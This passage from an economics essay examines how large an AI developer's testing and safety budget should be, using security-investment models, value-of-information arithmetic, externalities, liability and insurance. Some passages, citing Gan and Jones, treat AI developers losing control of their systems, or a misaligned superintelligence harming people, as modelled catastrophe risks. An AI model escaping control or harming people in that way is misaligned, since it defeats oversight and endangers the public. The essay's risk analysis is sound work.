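Companies with a legal duty to report incidents might still not learn of them. Segal points out that an employee who falls for a fake job interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who come forward.

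Reporting also can't reduce uncertainty much when losses have the heaviest tails. With ordinary data, halving the typical error in an average takes four times as many observations. With Pareto losses, it takes about eight times as many if α is 1.5, and about two million times as many if α is 1.05. Mandatory reporting could soon give developers a good estimate of what common incidents cost, but they would still have to rely on scenarios and judgement for the rare disasters that may dominate the total.

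## How large a testing budget do the estimates support?

A developer should add to its testing budget for as long as the next dollar removes more than a dollar of expected loss. If R(z) is the expected loss that a budget of z dollars removes, the net gain is R(z) − z. The gain is largest at the point where one more dollar of testing adds exactly one dollar to R:

R′(z) = 1

R′ is the slope of R, or the amount of loss that the last dollar removes.

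A testing budget can be too large even if it reduces expected losses by more than it costs. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first $10 million of testing reduces expected losses by $40 million, the next $10 million by $15 million, and a third $10 million by $6 million. The full $30 million reduces expected losses by $61 million, so a manager who compared only the totals would approve it. But the third $10 million costs $4 million more than it saves, so the developer would do better to stop at $20 million.

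The same rule applies to dividing money between finding faults and repairing them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical model of an attacker and a defender, treats the two separately. More discovery is worth buying only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, and the same condition applies to faster repair. Sometimes neither is worth buying because the existing defences are already good enough. A developer with a long queue of known faults should probably hire engineers to repair them before it hires more testers.

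### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known model of this kind of decision comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. An attack occurs with probability t. Without further spending it succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability, and costs the company λ. Gordon and Loeb write L for t × λ, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), which makes the net benefit

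[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

They assume that every extra dollar helps, but less than the dollar before. To get definite answers, they tried two "breach functions", which describe how the chance of success falls as spending rises:

S₁ = v / (αz + 1)^β

S₂ = v^(αz + 1)

The numbers α and β measure how productive the spending is. In S₁ with α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach. If an attack would certainly succeed without more protection and L is $400,000, the best budget is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. If the attack would succeed only half the time, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best budget is about $41,000, or 21%.

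With S₂, spending does little to protect a system that is already very vulnerable. An amount that cuts a 30% chance of a breach to 9% cuts a 90% chance only to 81%. With the same α and L as before, Gordon and Loeb find that the company should spend nothing unless the vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7, because there is little risk to remove below that range and removing it costs too much above it. A developer that publishes a model's weights may be above the range if users can easily strip out the safeguards. Slightly better safeguards would then hardly reduce the risk, but not publishing the weights would reduce it.

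Gordon and Loeb's most famous result is that, for both functions, the best budget is always below 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For S₁, the highest share that can ever be worthwhile works out as

(β / (β + 1))^(β + 1)

This limit is 25% when β is 1 and 32% when β is 3, and it approaches 37% as β grows. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the same function for AI accidents, which become rarer as a developer collects more safety training data. Gordon and Loeb require β to be at least 1, but Tsoy allows any positive value. If β were 0.5, the developer would need four times as much data to halve the accident rate, and the limit would be only 19%.

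Both papers leave out the losses that matter most for a frontier model. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. Gordon and Loeb limit the size of the loss, λ, because a company facing a ruinous loss would not simply weigh it by its probability, and they say their model isn't meant for protecting national assets. They also assume that the company has no new fixed costs, but a developer that has to build a secure test environment before running any tests would have them.

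### Where the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb proved the limit only for their two functions and some closely related ones, and left open whether it held for all functions that met their assumptions. Willemson showed that it does not in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by constructing functions that meet all the original assumptions but require spending up to 50% of the expected loss.

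In a simple example, suppose the expected loss is $100 million, and spending z million dollars on testing leaves a share (1 − z/100)² of it, so that $100 million would remove it all. Spending $50 million leaves a quarter of the expected loss and so removes $75 million. The next dollar of testing would remove one dollar of expected loss, and further spending would remove less than it costs, so $50 million is the best budget.

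Willemson then relaxed an assumption about the smoothness of the function, and the limit rose to almost 100%. For example, if each dollar of protection removes $1.11 of a $100 million expected loss until none is left, the company should spend the full $90 million it takes to remove the loss.

The 37% limit holds for a wide class of functions, an extension that *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) credits to the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov. It applies if the function is "log-convex", which means that each further dollar removes a constant or shrinking percentage of the remaining risk. In Willemson's example the percentage grows, because the last few dollars eliminate the last of the risk. Testing could also break the condition if detection follows the S-shape that Wagner considered possible for software tests, where early spending achieves little and later spending a lot. With such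 curves, the best budget can jump from nothing to a large sum and can exceed 37% of the expected loss, according to research reviewed by Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) also models the attacker, who decides whether an attack is worth the money. A defender may then do best by spending up to the whole potential loss, because enough protection makes the attacker give up. This reasoning fits deliberate misuse of a model better than accidents, which involve no attacker to deter.

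Little evidence shows which function is realistic. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured S₂ over S₁. The study tested only those two functions, so a third might have fitted better.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless applies the 37% limit to the budget for controlling AI agents, and concludes that a programme costing more than about a third of the expected harm is "over-insuring". That conclusion is too strong, because a developer that knows its own breach function can apply the marginal rule directly, and one that doesn't has no reason to trust the limit.

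### A worked case

The following example applies the rule to several kinds of incident. The figures are invented, and all losses fall within a year, so there is no discounting.

| Type of incident | Expected number | Loss from each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 20 | $2 million | $40 million |
| Serious | 0.3 | $300 million | $90 million |
| Disaster | 0.02 | $10 billion | $200 million |
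| Total | | | $330 million |

The developer can buy extra tests for $30 million, including the cost of repairs. The tests would detect half of the risk, the developer would act on 80% of what they found, and acting would avoid half of the associated loss. The tests would therefore remove 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% of the $330 million expected loss, or $66 million, for a net gain of $36 million. They would break even if they removed about 9% of the expected loss.

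Suppose the tests delay the release by two weeks, and each week costs $50 million in lost profit. The total cost rises to $130 million, and the tests have to remove 39% of the expected loss to break even. If they remove 20%, the developer loses a net $64 million by testing.

With the tests and incidents unchanged, the extra testing is worthwhile only if a week of delay costs less than $18 million. The earlier estimates for a company of Anthropic's size ranged from $8 million to $39 million a week, so they fall on both sides of that threshold. If a week of delay costs $50 million, the developer can justify a delay of about five days.

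The two-week delay also costs $100 million whether the developer runs one test or a hundred. Once the developer has accepted the delay, another $10 million test only has to reduce expected losses by $10 million to be worthwhile. A developer may therefore do best either by running only the tests that fit its existing schedule or by delaying release and testing heavily, rather than by delaying for only a few tests.

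The 2% chance of a disaster is the weakest number in the table, and it accounts for 61% of the expected loss. Changing it has a large effect:

| Chance of a disaster | Total expected loss | Reduction needed without delay | Reduction needed with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $150 million | 20% | 87% |
| 2% | $330 million | 9% | 39% |
| 5% | $630 million | 5% | 21% |
| 10% | $1.13 billion | 3% | 12% |

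Without a delay, tests that remove 20% of the expected loss at least break even in every row. With the delay, they are worth their cost only if the chance of a disaster is above 5.2%. Nobody knows the exact chance, but this break-even analysis only requires judging whether it is above or below that figure. Two experts who put it at 0.5% and 3% can still agree that the delay isn't worthwhile on these assumptions.

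The calculation assumes that the tests work equally well on all three kinds of incident, which is optimistic because testers often see minor faults but almost never see disasters. If the tests removed 20% of the minor and serious losses but none of the disaster losses, they would save $26 million, which is less than the $30 million they cost even without a delay. To break even, they would also need to remove 2% of the disaster losses without the delay, or 52% with it.

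By the same calculation, if the chance of a disaster is 2%, the developer should spend at most $66 million on the tests, including the cost of delay. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar limit on upfront spending for organisations that are considering language models for security operations, and uses Monte Carlo simulation to allow for uncertain inputs.

### The value of information

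The developer could also pay to improve the 2% estimate before deciding. The value of information is the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of a decision. *The Last Expectation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in words is

value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost when choosing after the result

The second term is an average over all possible test results, assuming the developer makes the best choice for each one.

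Suppose the 2% is an average, and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 8%. With the two-week delay, testing would lose $94 million if the figure is 0.5% and gain $56 million if it is 8%. On average it would lose $64 million, so without further information the developer would not test. If a study could reveal the true figure, the developer would test only if it were 8%. The study is therefore worth up to $11.2 million (20% of $56 million).

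That is the value of perfect information. As *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) explains, it is an upper limit on what any imperfect study of the same number can be worth. A real panel of experts would sometimes be wrong:

- If the panel gives the right answer 90% of the time, it is worth about $2.6 million.
- If it is right 80% of the time, it is worth nothing. When it reports the high figure, there is still an even chance that the low one is true, and the developer should still decline to test.

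*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for funding trial projects, therefore compares the cost of an experiment with the value of the information that specific experiment would provide. If the cost is higher, the framework recommends against the experiment unless another reason for it is stated. A $5 million panel that was right 90% of the time would fail this test, even though its cost is well below the $11.2 million limit.

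Without the delay, even perfect information about the chance of a disaster would have no value here. The tests would gain $6 million if that chance were 0.5% and $156 million if it were 8%, so the developer should run them either way. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) states the general principle that information is valuable because it changes a decision, not because it is true.

### What a clean test result is worth

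Testing a model also spends money on information, so the same principle applies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change a developer's mind. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that a model does something harmful on one prompt in 1,000 or on one in 2,000. If it runs 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, and sees no harm, the chance that the model has the higher rate falls from 50% to about 44%. That drop is unlikely to change a release decision.

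The evidence a developer needs depends on the cost of each mistake. If releasing the worse model would cost ten times as much as needlessly delaying the better one, the developer should release only when the odds are at least ten to one in favour of the better one. Starting from even odds, reaching that level takes about 4,600 clean prompts, which would cost $92,000 at the earlier invented price of $20 a run. If both rates were 100 times lower, it would take about 460,000 prompts and cost $9.2 million. If they were ten times higher, 458 prompts would be enough.

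Adding more prompts is often a poor use of a testing budget. Kaur shows that a test is informative when unsafe models fail it far more often than safe ones. If a skilled attacker can draw harm from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from the benchmark. An attacker who succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence. A developer might therefore gain more from a few excellent testers than from a larger benchmark, provided the testers succeed far more often against unsafe models than safe ones.

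Kaur's calculation applies to a harm the developer already has in mind. For faults nobody has thought of, testers can use a method biologists apply to undiscovered species. If 10,000 test tasks reveal 40 kinds of failure, and 12 of those kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next task reveals a new kind is roughly 12 in 10,000. As testing continues and new kinds of failure stop appearing, this estimate falls, and so does the value of another day of testing.

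A tester who checks the figure repeatedly and stops at the first good one will tend to stop too early, because some good figures are due to luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on how often new failures would occur. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks, and it can also allow for test tasks that differ from the tasks in real use. It does not cover how much new failures would cost, so a developer would still have to estimate the cost of a failure it had never seen.

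### Keeping the option to wait

A release with a positive expected value may still be a mistake if the developer could learn more by waiting. Economists call the freedom to decide later a real option.

Suppose publishing a model's weights would earn $100 million, but there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cause $1 billion in losses. Publishing now is worth $50 million on average. If the developer instead spends $20 million on a month of tests that are certain to reveal the fault, it will publish only if the model is sound. That is worth 0.95 × $100 million − $20 million = $75 million. (Real tests would miss some faults, which would make waiting less attractive.)

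Waiting is valuable here because nobody can recall published weights. If the developer kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it quickly, the same fault might cost only $200 million. Releasing now would then be worth $90 million, and the month of testing would be a waste.

The option has value because the losses are uncertain. If the developer knew that the release would cause $50 million of losses, publishing now would still be worth $50 million, but a month of testing would cost $20 million and reveal nothing new. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a general version of this for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. When the future is more uncertain but no better or worse on average, waiting and small trials can become more valuable, while the value of committing now stays the same. Tewari also finds that even under uncertainty, a trial is justified only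 if the company learns enough from it to cover its cost, and that otherwise the company should wait.

Tewari, an investor, leaves out competition to keep the model simple. This is a serious omission for a frontier developer, because a rival may release a similar AI model during the month of testing. The option can then lose much of its commercial value, and some of its safety value if the rival's model has the same fault.

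Developers also have options between full release and waiting. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of a frontier AI system that can find software flaws. A public release helps both attackers and defenders, and attackers can often exploit a flaw before defenders can distribute a fix. Giving the system to defenders first was the best strategy at every cost the study examined. An early release to defenders also brings in some revenue while the developer is still learning about the system, so it can cost less than a complete delay.

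### When early spending beats later spending

The Gordon–Loeb model covers a single period, so it can't show whether to spend now or later. Krutilla and colleagues extend it to many years. In their version, a security asset is worth buying if the losses it prevents each year at least equal its cost multiplied by the sum of the discount rate and the rate at which it loses value. At a 10% discount rate, a simulated company network that costs $10 million and loses half its value each year would have to prevent $6 million in expected losses a year. If new models made it useless within a year, it would have to prevent $11 million. Developers should therefore be more willing to pay early for tools that several models can share than for tests that will be obsolete after one generation of models.

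Part of a safety budget is better spent after incidents begin. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana et al., 2025) assumes that each cyberattack makes another more likely for a while, as often happens when attackers discover a new weakness. In the paper's simulations, a company that raises its spending when attacks arrive does significantly better than one with a fixed budget. Misuse of AI models might cluster in the same way, for example after someone publishes a jailbreak. A developer that had spent its whole safety budget before release would have no money left to respond.

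The economist Li Gan makes the most direct case for spending early. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that is developing ever more capable AI over 18 months. Safety research, which includes testing, produces knowledge that lowers the risk from every later model. The value of pausing development for a month to do more of it is roughly

v = m × A − w

Here A is the total risk still ahead, m is the share of it that a month's research removes, and w is the risk from running the current model during that month. Early on, A is large and w is small. Near the end, most of the risk has passed and the current model is dangerous, so a pause can add more risk than it removes.

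In Gan's main scenario, the company has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI if it develops at full speed. A one-month pause at the start lowers this to about 72%. The benefit of a pause shrinks over time and disappears just before month 16.

Waiting can still be right if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if early findings stop applying to later models. Gan compares four versions of a year-long pause:

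| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 44 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9 | 48 points |

A long wait is best only when both conditions hold, and even then, starting at once would achieve a 45-point fall. The penalty for starting too early is small in all four versions.

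*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about computing power. In the same scenario, shifting some of it from customers to safety research, with larger shifts early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Shifting more early helps because knowledge gained sooner protects against more of the remaining risk, and customers lose less while models are weaker.

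These percentages are forecasters' judgements, not measurements. The argument also depends on the knowledge gained staying useful for later models. A new method for detecting deception may help with the next five models, but another thousand runs on a finished model mostly reveal facts about that model. Gan's results therefore support early spending on safety methods more strongly than they support more testing before each release.

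### Choosing without reliable probabilities

The marginal rule depends on an expected loss, and there may not be a usable one. If losses are so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite, following the rule can mean spending without limit. More often, the developer has no good reason to choose an estimate of 2% over 0.2% or 10%. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty and have other rules for making decisions under it.

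They can be compared by adding a third choice to the worked case. The developer can run no extra tests, run the $30 million tests without a delay and remove 20% of the expected loss, or accept the two-week delay and run longer tests that remove 40%, at a total cost of $130 million. For each choice, the table gives the cost of testing plus the remaining expected loss.

| Choice | 0.2% chance of disaster | 2% chance | 10% chance | Largest regret |
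|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tests | $150 million | $330 million | $1,130 million | $322 million |
| Quick tests | $150 million | $294 million | $934 million | $126 million |
| Long tests | $220 million | $328 million | $808 million | $70 million |

A developer that trusts the 2% estimate should choose the quick tests. One that wants the lowest cost in the worst case should choose the long tests, for which the total expected cost is $808 million if the chance of disaster is 10%.

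The last column is for minimax regret, a rule that selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the one the developer would have made knowing the true probability. The quick tests cost $126 million more than the long ones if the probability is 10%, while the long tests cost at most $70 million more than the best alternative. The rule therefore also selects the long tests.

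These rules don't require the developer to choose a single probability, but they do require a range. If the highest plausible probability were 5% instead of 10%, the largest regret would be $26 million for the quick tests and would stay at $70 million for the long ones. Minimax regret would then favour the quick tests, while the worst-case rule would still favour the long ones. A developer that reports its rule but not its range therefore leaves out an assumption that may have determined the result.

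Gan counts a safety promise as a guarantee only if it holds for every level of research productivity that the evidence cannot rule out. For example, a regulator might promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. In the main scenario, no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore be valuable even if it left the best estimate unchanged, because it could rule out the worst cases.

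A rule can also change as evidence arrives. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a regulator that doesn't know what companies have learned about the dangers of their own technology. A tax on research can fail badly, because a company that is slightly too optimistic will pay it and continue. A firm limit that the regulator adjusts as it learns gives the best worst-case result. A developer could set itself a similar limit by releasing a model to 10,000 users and raising the number only when monitoring data support it. It would have to decide before the release what evidence would be enough, because the limit would already be reducing its sales when the data came in.

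## What happens when the costs fall on other people?

The testing budgets so far were calculated as if the developer pays for all the harm its model causes. If it pays for only part, it will stop testing too early. In the earlier example, the best budget was $20 million, because the first $10 million of testing reduced expected losses by $40 million and the second reduced them by $15 million. If other people pay half of the losses, the second $10 million saves the developer only $7.5 million, so the developer makes more money by stopping at $10 million. If other people pay four fifths, the first $10 million saves the developer only $8 million, so it makes the most money by doing no extra testing.

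Economists call costs that fall on outsiders external costs. If the developer pays a share s of the losses, its best budget is the one at which

s × R′(z) = 1

while the best budget for the public is still the one at which R′(z) = 1. A developer that pays half the losses therefore stops when another dollar of testing would still remove two dollars of loss.

The developer often bears only a small share of the costs of an incident. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never learn which model they used. Armour and colleagues also found that investors tend to ignore harm to outsiders.

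### Losses too large to pay

A company can't pay out more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a model creates a 0.1% annual chance of an epidemic that would cost $5 trillion, and the developer could raise at most $50 billion to compensate the victims. The expected loss is $5 billion a year for the public but $50 million for the developer. A $200 million testing programme that halved the risk would save the public $2.5 billion a year and the developer $25 million.

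The developer also gains nothing financially from making such a disaster smaller. A safeguard that limited the epidemic's cost to $100 billion would save the public $4.9 trillion if the epidemic happened, but the developer would be bankrupt either way. Its executives may still pay for the safeguard because they don't want to cause an epidemic.

### Rivals gain from a delay

Part of what a developer loses by delaying a release goes to its competitors. In the earlier worked case, $30 million of tests removed $66 million of expected loss, but a two-week delay cost the developer another $100 million in profit. If $70 million of that profit went to rivals, the industry as a whole would lose only $30 million. The tests and the delay would then cost $60 million in total and be worth having, although the developer would be $64 million worse off. (Customers would also lose two weeks' use of a better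 model, which could tip the balance back.)

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this competition matters when the shared danger is a catastrophe. Three companies race through the last stage of AI development, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risks added together, before a company will accept it. The answer is

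N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, the delay must reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule slowed all three companies together, 0.25 points would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize. Another half a point arises because each company counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds.

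In this scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one company slows to that pace, the chance is 57%, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%.

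Gan did not measure κ, the strength of competition, but set it so that the three companies put half their computing power into research. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and then works out how much each cause contributes to it. Evidence of competitive pressure comes from another source. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and notes that frontier developers must outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that spending.

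### When the customer pays for the accident

A developer can also impose external costs on its own customers. Tsoy models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much safety training to add themselves, and finally compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

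The provider has to share the gain from safety spending with its customers. Suppose ten travel agencies use the model, and each dollar the provider spends on safety saves each agency 15 cents. The agencies save $1.50 in total, so the industry as a whole benefits from the spending. But if bargaining gives the provider half of those savings, it gets back only 75 cents per dollar, so it doesn't spend the money. The agencies would be better off paying the provider to do the work, but they negotiate separately, and no agency wants to pay for a benefit that its competitors also receive.

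The provider can collect far less safety data than would be best for the industry. If the firms pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the best amount. φ is the provider's bargaining power, and ρ measures how well its general safety data carry over to the firms' particular tasks. If both are 0.5, the provider collects about a quarter of the best amount.

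In that case, however, the firms make up the difference with their own training, so the finished products are just as safe but cost the industry more. Competition even pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can take business from the others. Safety can suffer when the firms rely entirely on the provider's training.

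In Tsoy's analysis, requiring a minimum level of safety for the provider's model never lowers total safety, and a moderate requirement can raise profits. A very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents increase investment in safety but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at the taxpayer's expense.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. The main measure of welfare also excludes the harm accidents do to consumers, so even the "best" amount of safety in the travel agency example could be too low for the public. The provider has no liability in the main model, though Tsoy finds that adding liability changes little.

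### How much is it worth to prevent a catastrophe?

If AI killed everyone, almost all the cost would fall on people outside the company that built it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what the public should pay to reduce that risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

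How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, the risk left after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is now the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how well the money works. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, money could remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones counts only people alive today. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

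| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of yearly GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values for the main inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third, it was zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, the best budget falls to zero if the initial risk is lowered to 0.1%.

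One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, enough to buy 58,000 level 3 audits at $5 million each. The estimate is too large to be a budget for model testing alone, and it covers anything that would reduce the risk. Jones had to assume how much the spending would reduce the risk because nobody has measured it. A developer that used the 8.1% to justify a particular test would still have to show that the test reduces the risk.

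Other economists reach similar conclusions. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year even if the risk is at the low end of expert estimates. But they assume that the payment removes the danger completely, which no available measure does. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, even without counting benefits to distant future generations. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and leaves out what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

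### When should the money go to safety research?

In Gan's model of computing power, where early safety research cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, a regulator decides how much of an AI company's computing power to move to safety research. The company puts 50% into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

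If the regulator raises safety research's share of computing power to a constant 14.8%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 58%. The plan that lowers it to 51% costs customers no more, but it gives safety research more than a third of the computing power at the start and returns that share to 5% by the midpoint of the rise in capability. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% to begin with, putting more computing power into safety research early lowers it to 14%.

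Front-loading does best here, assuming that a lost service costs the same whenever customers lose it, that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that safety progress depends on safety research's share of computing power rather than the absolute amount. Waiting could be better only if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5% a month at some point, and even a steady threefold rise over the whole period would not be enough.

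Gan also asks whether the computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the service they get now, while taking it from research delays better models. If research already uses more than about 64% of the computing power, slowing research costs less. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But some of that spending served free users, so the research share could still be below 64%.

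### What Ford's memo really calculated

Putting a price on lives makes many people uneasy, and the usual cautionary example is the Ford Pinto, a small car with a fuel tank that could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) alleged that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap improvements because they would not be profitable, according to an internal analysis that put a dollar value on human life.

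Ford did write the memo, in 1973, to argue against a rule proposed by the federal road safety regulator. It covered fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and included cars and light trucks from every manufacturer. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) reproduces the figures. Adding an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns valued at $67,000 each and the loss of 2,100 vehicles valued at $700 each, for a total benefit of $49.5 million.

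Ford had taken the $200,000 from the regulator's own estimates of what a death costs society. The figure did not include what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits, so Ford was calculating the cost to society. In the popular story, the company weighs only its own costs, as a developer does when it leaves out harm to outsiders.

The memo's conclusion still depended on one disputed number, the value of a life. If Ford had set that value above about $690,000, the $11 part would have been worth fitting. Jones's $10 million is roughly $1.3 million in early-1970s prices, so today's standard figure would have reversed the conclusion. Anyone who saw only the totals of $137 million and $49.5 million might not have realised that the result depended on this value.

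Some critics would object even if the price were correct. The people who profit from releasing a model are often not the people it might kill, and the victims never agreed to the exchange. A surplus for the developer doesn't compensate someone who has died. Agencies also base the $10 million figure on what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death, so it may be a poor measure of the loss of a whole city.

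The usual reply is that every budget implicitly puts a price on a life. A developer that turns down a $50 million test expected to prevent five deaths has acted as if a life were worth less than $10 million. A developer that refuses to do this calculation still makes the choice, but is less likely to notice inconsistencies, such as spending $200 million to prevent one death elsewhere.

This reply works well for choosing between tests. It is a weaker defence of exposing strangers to a risk, because a choice can imply a price even if the price is unfair or the developer had no right to set it. A public authority could instead cap the risk that any release may impose on outsiders, and let developers find the cheapest way to stay below the cap. The cap would also imply a price, but voters could hold someone responsible for it.

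### Liability

Courts can make the developer pay some of the outside costs by ordering it to compensate the victims. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. This is the expected-loss rule from the last section, applied to everyone's losses and not just the developer's. A developer that skipped $30 million of tests that would have removed $66 million of expected loss would be negligent by this formula.

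A court has to work out those figures after an incident, and may know much less about the tests than the developer does. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if the developer was careful, so it has a reason to use its own knowledge to decide which tests are worthwhile.

Proving causation is a problem under either rule. In an ordinary American civil case, the victim must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the attributable fraction is one sixth, as in the earlier cyberattack example, a victim with no other evidence will lose. The developer then pays nothing, even though its model increased the risk. If the fraction were 60%, the developer might have to pay for all the damage.

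The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, makes some of this easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. If a company defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it can't use its failure to test as an excuse. But only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial losses. A patient injured by a cyberattack on a hospital might have a case, but the hospital would not.

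None of this helps when the loss is more than the company can pay. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become disasters. If a $1 million accident had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, a court could add $1 billion to the award. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But the court would have to estimate that probability, and an estimate of one in 100 would raise the added damages to $10 billion.

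### Insurance

Insurance turns a rare large loss into a yearly premium. If insurers charge less to developers that test more, developers see the benefit of testing right away instead of after a disaster. If the premium is the same for everyone, insurance can weaken the incentive to test, because developers no longer pay for the accidents they fail to prevent.

Many insurers would prefer not to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that bought the policy, or with the victim if that company can't pay. A bank whose policy excludes AI might demand that the developer cover its losses,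 which would put the cost on the company that decides how much to test. A small business would probably lack the bargaining power to do the same.

The available insurance is also small compared with the largest losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover against new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

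A government could require developers to carry insurance. American nuclear power plants must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site, and their operators share the cost of a larger accident up to a legal limit. A similar scheme for frontier AI would give every developer a reason to care how well the others test, since each would share the cost of the others' accidents. The public would still pay for anything above the limit.

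### Fines and government purchasing

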